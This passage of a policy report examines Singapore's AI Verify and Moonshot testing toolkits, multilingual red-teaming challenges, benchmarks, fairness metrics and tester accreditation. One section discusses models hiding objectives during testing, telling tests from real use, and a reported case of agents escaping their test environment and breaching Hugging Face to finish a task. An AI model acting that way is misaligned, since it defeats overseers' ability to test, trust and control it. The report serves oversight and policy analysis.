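A second challenge, in January 2026, provided a better comparison. More than 80 participants from 14 countries attacked the same seven simulated applications in English and in a regional language, trying to make them reveal protected data. IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026) divides the attacks into four types. Three succeeded more often in the regional languages, with gaps ranging from one percentage point to 31 (53 per cent against 22 per cent in English). The fourth succeeded more often in English, at 38 per cent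 against 26. A good score in English is therefore a poor guide to how well an application protects data in Khmer or Lao.

A translated English test would miss some of these problems. Before the first challenge, experts from each country chose the forms of bias that concerned them most. India added caste and South Korea added physical appearance, neither of which was among the common categories. For a Pacific island state, the equivalent might be clan or home island, and only people who live there could write convincing questions about them.

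They would also have to mark the answers, which IMDA found the hardest part of the 2024 project. Annotators rejected about four in ten of the replies participants had flagged in each round, and disagreed about what counted as bias. IMDA's own staff supplied 23 annotators, more than some small states could spare. IMDA has since been looking for ways to automate the work, and planned to turn the 2024 data into benchmarks.

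The 2024 challenge ran on Humane Intelligence's platform, not Moonshot. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), an overview of the second event, does not mention Moonshot either. It lists government bodies from Brunei, Cambodia, Laos, Myanmar and the Philippines among the observers, so several of Singapore's neighbours have at least seen this kind of testing first-hand. Moonshot could still be used afterwards to store the resulting questions and rerun them on each new model.

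### Influence through shared benchmarks and standards

A small state can also benefit from Singapore's work without installing anything, if that work becomes part of international tests and standards. One example is AILuminate, a safety benchmark from MLCommons that the AI Verify Foundation helped to develop and that supplies many of Moonshot's prompts. It covers 12 kinds of hazard, including violent crime, self-harm, privacy and bad medical advice, and grades a system on a five-step scale from "Poor" to "Excellent" (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, *AILUMINATE*, 2025).

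The first version worked only in American English and tested one prompt and one reply at a time. The foundation was leading the effort to add Chinese, and MLCommons also planned French and Hindi versions. This gives Singapore a say in how a widely backed benchmark handles one of the country's official languages. But the planned languages all have very many speakers. Smaller languages would come later, if at all, and governments that wanted them included would probably have to contribute people or money.

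Singapore has mapped AI Verify to the US risk management framework and to ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard on how organisations should manage their AI systems. The ISO/IEC 42001 mapping, published by the AI Verify Foundation, matches the standard's controls to AI Verify's process checks, so a company can reuse its AI Verify records when preparing for a 42001 audit. Completing AI Verify does not certify a company, so it would still have to pass the audit.

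The most ambitious step is a proposed standard for the tests themselves. On 20 April 2026, Enterprise Singapore and IMDA announced that Singapore had put forward ISO/IEC 42119-8, on methods for benchmarking and red teaming generative AI systems, to make results easier to reproduce and compare. Participants in the Assurance Pilot had similarly asked that two testers examining the same system should reach the same result. The international AI standards committee was due to discuss the proposal that week in Singapore, at a meeting of more than 35 national bodies. Alongside the meeting, Singapore and its partners held training in AI standards for ASEAN members and a workshop for standards bodies and policymakers from 15 countries.

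Other countries still have to agree to the proposal, which usually takes years and may change the text substantially. If it succeeds, a small government could cite the standard in a contract instead of writing its own test methods, and suppliers could meet the requirement with Moonshot or any other suitable tool.

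## How much do the results prove, and is voluntary testing enough?

A supplier that runs AI Verify or Moonshot can give a government a report of test scores, and scores tend to look more certain than they are. AI Verify's own documentation warns that the framework does not define ethical standards and that a system may still be risky or biased after testing. Some weaknesses come from the measures, and some from the small number of inputs that testers try. Others come from leaving the company in charge of its own test, and a law could do most to fix these.

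### Disputed measures of fairness and explainability

*Risky Analysis* (Kaye and Dixon, 2023) reviewed AI governance tools from around the world for the World Privacy Forum, a non-profit research group. It found that more than 38 per cent of the tools mentioned, recommended or used at least one of three measures that researchers had criticised as unreliable or unsuitable. Andrews's *Well-intentioned debiasing methods that hamper AI governance tools* puts the number of tools reviewed at 18, so the share is seven tools. The review came out in December 2023, before Moonshot existed, and describes an early version of AI Verify.

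Two of the three measures are SHAP and a related method, LIME, and the third is an automated form of an American hiring rule. Kaye and Dixon report that AI Verify used SHAP, and that the 2022 pilot included AI Fairness 360, an IBM software library with a bias-removal algorithm linked to the hiring rule. They do not list LIME among AI Verify's methods. LIME explains a prediction by sampling random variations around it, so a second run on the same case can give a different explanation.

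One objection to SHAP is that its results depend on what the modeller counts as a separate input. In the earlier example of a loan model, SHAP attributed 0.25 of the increase in the estimate to income and 0.15 to credit history. Suppose the bank's data records credit history in two columns with the same information, and the model needs only one of them. SHAP then divides the increase among three inputs. Income's share rises to about 0.27, and the two credit columns get about 0.07 each. The applicant and the prediction haven't changed, but each credit column appears to matter only about a quarter as much as income.

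Kaye and Dixon also point out that SHAP approximates a complicated model with a simpler one, which can mislead. They cite a survey in which many data scientists who used SHAP-based tools could not accurately say what the values meant. Some trusted the tools anyway because they were popular.

SHAP's rough guide to which inputs matter is still useful to a developer looking for faults, and some of the researchers Kaye and Dixon cite accept this. It is much weaker as an answer to someone who wants to know why a bank refused them a loan. Other researchers in the review recommend directly interpretable models for high-stakes decisions, as does AI Verify's framework.

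The hiring rule, known as the four-fifths rule, comes from US guidelines of 1978. Selecting one group at less than 80 per cent of the rate for the most-selected group counts as evidence of adverse impact. The loan model described earlier would pass, because it approves 100 of 200 applicants in the first group and 82 of 200 in the second, which is 82 per cent of the first group's rate. Yet it rejects creditworthy people in the second group nearly three times as often as those in the first. The chair of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission warned in 2023 that differences small enough to pass the rule could still amount to disparate impact.

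AI Verify does not impose this rule, but Kaye and Dixon found a reference to it in the 2022 guidance for the Veritas financial tests. A user who sees the threshold of 80 in the Veritas sample command could easily mistake it for an official standard.

Kaye and Dixon used documents, published research and interviews to establish that AI Verify contained a disputed measure, but they didn't identify a company that the measure misled. In *Uncovering Areas for AI Governance Tools Refinement through Real-World Use Case Analysis*, Kaye (2025) compared how organisations implemented tools from Canada, Chile and Singapore. The comparison pointed to possible improvements in how users apply and interpret the metrics, and raised questions about the users' own interests and motives. Kaye concluded that governments should assess these tools before releasing them, but that some shortcomings may appear only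 in use. The lack of detailed results from AI Verify's users is therefore a serious gap.

### What a clean test result can show

Suppose a ministry sends 200 prompts to a chatbot and finds no failures. If the chatbot's true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)<sup>200</sup>, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 1.5 per cent. The ministry can therefore rule out a failure rate above 1.5 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, but it cannot rule out lower rates at that confidence level. A shortcut for estimating this limit is to divide 3 by the number of prompts, which here gives 3/200, or 1.5 per cent.

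| Prompts tested with no failure | Highest failure rate still plausible | Bad replies that rate would mean in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 5% | 500 |
| 100 | 3% | 300 |
| 200 | 1.5% | 150 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |

The first two rows match the sizes of Moonshot's Singapore safety set and its privacy set.

Even these figures are optimistic, because the calculation assumes that the prompts are independent and the scoring is perfect. If the ministry wrote 20 questions and reworded each one ten times, and the chatbot treats all ten versions alike, the test has only 20 real trials and the ceiling rises to about 14 per cent. If the language model that judges the replies misses one failure in five, the ceiling for 200 prompts rises from 1.5 to 1.9 per cent.

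The most doubtful assumption is that the prompts represent what users will ask. Experts write benchmark questions to cover particular risks rather than drawing them at random from a ministry's future conversations. A clean result on Moonshot's 59 safety questions supports a claim about similar questions in the same language. It is not evidence about a question in Khmer, a 40-page attachment or any other type of input that the tester left out. A failure rate is also the wrong measure of safety against an attacker, who can keep trying until one prompt works and then reuse it.

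### Properties that a model could hide

More prompts would lower the ceiling for ordinary mistakes. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that more prompts would not help with some of the most serious risks. Laws and guidelines increasingly call for evidence that a model has no hidden objectives and will not escape human control. Benchmarks and red teaming examine only what the model does under test. A model that conceals a hidden objective during testing will produce the same record as a model that has none. The test prompts are then never representative in the sense used in the calculation above, because the model behaves differently once the test is over.

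Seth and Sankarapu, of Lexsi Labs, compared 21 laws, guidelines and other governance documents. They asked how much access to a model each document's evidence assumes, and whether an independent tester can usually get that access. AI Verify did best, with the only partly green rating. This means that outsiders can routinely check some of the claims it covers, including those about bias metrics and robustness to specified inputs. They rated it amber for claims about deception and hidden objectives, which its tests do not measure.

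Seth and Sankarapu accept that the rating depends partly on judgement, although AI Verify is one of only four entries they checked against primary texts. The rating is also somewhat generous, because they call behavioural tests "sufficient" for limits on bias and robustness, but even an easily repeated test can use the wrong metric or too few prompts.

The argument about hidden objectives matters little for most of the systems that AI Verify and Moonshot target. A bank's credit model does not form hidden plans, and the main risk with a chatbot that answers questions about annual leave is that it will give the wrong number of days. The argument does apply to the large model underneath such a chatbot, which usually comes from another company. A ministry that rents the model over an API can test its replies but cannot look inside it.

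Seth and Sankarapu want testers to add evidence from a model's internal workings. In one study they cite, researchers trained simple classifiers called linear probes on a model's internal activity. The probes caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive replies and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of honest ones. The method needs access that outside testers rarely have, and Seth and Sankarapu concede that such techniques are not yet mature enough to be conclusive. They propose voluntary trials with the companies that build the largest models, but a small state's technology office could do little with this proposal.

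Agents bring the problem closer to ordinary applications. They take many steps, each of which can compound an earlier mistake, and some models can distinguish tests from real use. Chee reported that OpenAI agents had escaped their test environment and breached the AI software repository Hugging Face to complete a task. IMDA's October kit relies on agent logs, which should reveal many unauthorised actions but cover only what the agent did during the test. Restricting an agent's permissions also helps because, if the restrictions hold, it limits the damage whatever the model's aims are.

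### Who chooses the tests and sees the results

A company that runs either toolkit picks the tests, sees the results first and can keep them private. Kaye, interviewed in *How To Assess AI Governance Tools* (Hendrix, 2024), objected to developers "grading their own homework". AI Verify has one safeguard against this. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Sample Report*, only an unmodified report that the toolkit generated in line with the framework counts as an AI Verify report, so a company that deletes a bad score can no longer use that name for its report.

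A company can rerun a test and publish only the best result, without altering any report. Suppose a chatbot fails on 1 per cent of prompts. A test with 200 fresh prompts has about a 13 per cent chance of finding no failure. If the company runs the test ten times, with new prompts each time, the chance that at least one run finds no failure is about 76 per cent. Moonshot's open test sets also let a developer see many of the questions in advance and tune the chatbot to pass them.

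Singapore's main reasons for leaving companies in charge are confidentiality and the risk of setting fixed rules too early. The AI Verify Foundation describes the national approach as one that "maximises innovation and adoption with appropriate guardrails" (reported in Roy Choudhury, 2026, *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms*).

Although confidentiality is a good reason to run the tests in private, it is a poor reason to withhold the scores, since a bank could publish its fairness gap without releasing any customer's record. The argument about timing is stronger, particularly for agents, whose test methods are still new, but it has weakened for language models. Singapore has proposed an international standard on benchmarking and red teaming, which suggests that its officials think some of the methods for testing language models are ready to be standardised.

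Large technology companies have been involved in AI Verify from the start, and they hold most of the votes on the AI Verify Foundation's roadmap. The foundation's *AI Verify Primer* (2023) invited companies to help shape the regulator's testing framework. The catalogue of language-model tests that followed in October 2023 recommended some tests from OpenAI and Google.

Kaye accepts that developers should take part, because they know how their systems work. Anyone can also inspect the open-source code, and neither Kaye's interview nor the 2023 review identifies a test that a member weakened to suit itself. But members could still steer the roadmap towards tests their products already pass, and an outsider reading the code would not notice which tests were missing. Chile deals with the same conflict in its bidding terms for public AI projects by asking the agency buying the system, rather than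 the vendor, to decide how to measure fairness.

### Accrediting outside testers

Singapore has partly addressed the problem of self-assessment through the AI Tester Accreditation Programme, which the foundation launched on 14 October 2026. The programme covers firms that offer technical testing of generative AI applications as a service, not firms that only sell a testing product. Josephine Teo, the minister responsible, said the aim was to set standards and give people confidence in the testers.

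The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* sets out the criteria for accrediting testing firms. The foundation checks whether a firm can perform the tests it advertises, using guidelines such as the Starter Kit for LLM applications. It also looks at the firm's track record, finances and capacity to take on work, and expects a commitment to do business in Singapore. Application and accreditation are free, and firms must apply for renewal after 12 months.

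The first five accredited firms are AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. All five were among six interested organisations the foundation listed after announcing the programme in May. According to AsiaOne, IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, said accreditation recognises specific skills and does not mean a firm can test every type of AI system.

The foundation also acknowledges that an accredited firm's assessment covers only an agreed set of risks at one point in time. It does not cover later changes to the application, new kinds of risk or problems that arise when the application connects to other companies' systems. The organisation buying the test is still responsible for deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

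Accreditation should make it easier to find a competent tester, which is hard in such a young market, but it does less to change developers' incentives. A developer can still hire the tester, agree the scope and withhold an unwelcome report. The published criteria do not address a tester's independence from its clients or from the foundation. This matters because Resaro is also one of the foundation's voting members. There is no sign that its membership affected the accreditation decision, but a conflict-of-interest rule would make the scheme easier to trust.

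### Detailed guidance without a duty to follow it

Better testers cannot help if a company decides not to test at all, as Singapore's voluntary system allows. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) compares the official AI policies of seven countries and the European Union, and scores how much detail a policy contains separately from whether anyone has to obey it. Under this approach, Singapore can score highly for describing good practice and get a different score for legal force.

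Prabhakar and colleagues see advantages in guidance because a government can update it faster than a statute, and companies get practical advice before there is agreement on binding rules. The drawback is weaker protection for people harmed by an AI system. AI Verify creates no penalty for companies that ignore it and no general right to redress, although a person may still have a claim under another law, such as the personal data law.

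A small state could also choose an approach between Singapore's and a law with heavy fines. Japan's AI Promotion Act, which took full effect in September 2025, lets the government request information, issue guidance and publicise non-compliance, but sets no fines for private companies. A small state could adapt this idea by requiring companies to disclose their test results without setting a pass mark. This would address the problem of unpublished reports if the rule covered every test run.

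Self-assessment can be compulsory, at least within government. Canada's federal institutions must complete a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, for the automated systems they plan to use. It produces a score, and a higher score can trigger requirements such as peer review and human involvement in decisions. The results go on a public website. When Canada's immigration department assessed a system for sorting visitor applications, it answered "yes" to a question about replacing human judgement, and the system was rated level 2, meaning moderate impact.

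AI Verify and Moonshot could support binding rules without changes to the software. The law would specify which systems needed testing, what counted as a pass and who would check the results. However, making the tests compulsory would not improve the evidence they produce. A regulator can require a lender to measure the gap in approval rates between two groups, and an independent tester can repeat the measurement. If the regulator also required proof that a chatbot had no hidden objectives, companies would submit Moonshot scores, which could not prove it. Seth and Sankarapu recommend that laws treat these two kinds of claim separately. It would also be unwise to name a particular method such as SHAP in a statute, since researchers may discredit it long before parliament amends the law.

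Companies that sell to Europe already face binding rules. Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, govern its data, document it, allow for human oversight and monitor it after sale. The EU revised the timetable for several of these duties in 2026. An AI Verify report does not replace the Act's conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a high-risk system meets the legal requirements. However, a Singaporean exporter could reuse some of the report's fairness measurements and process records as supporting evidence.
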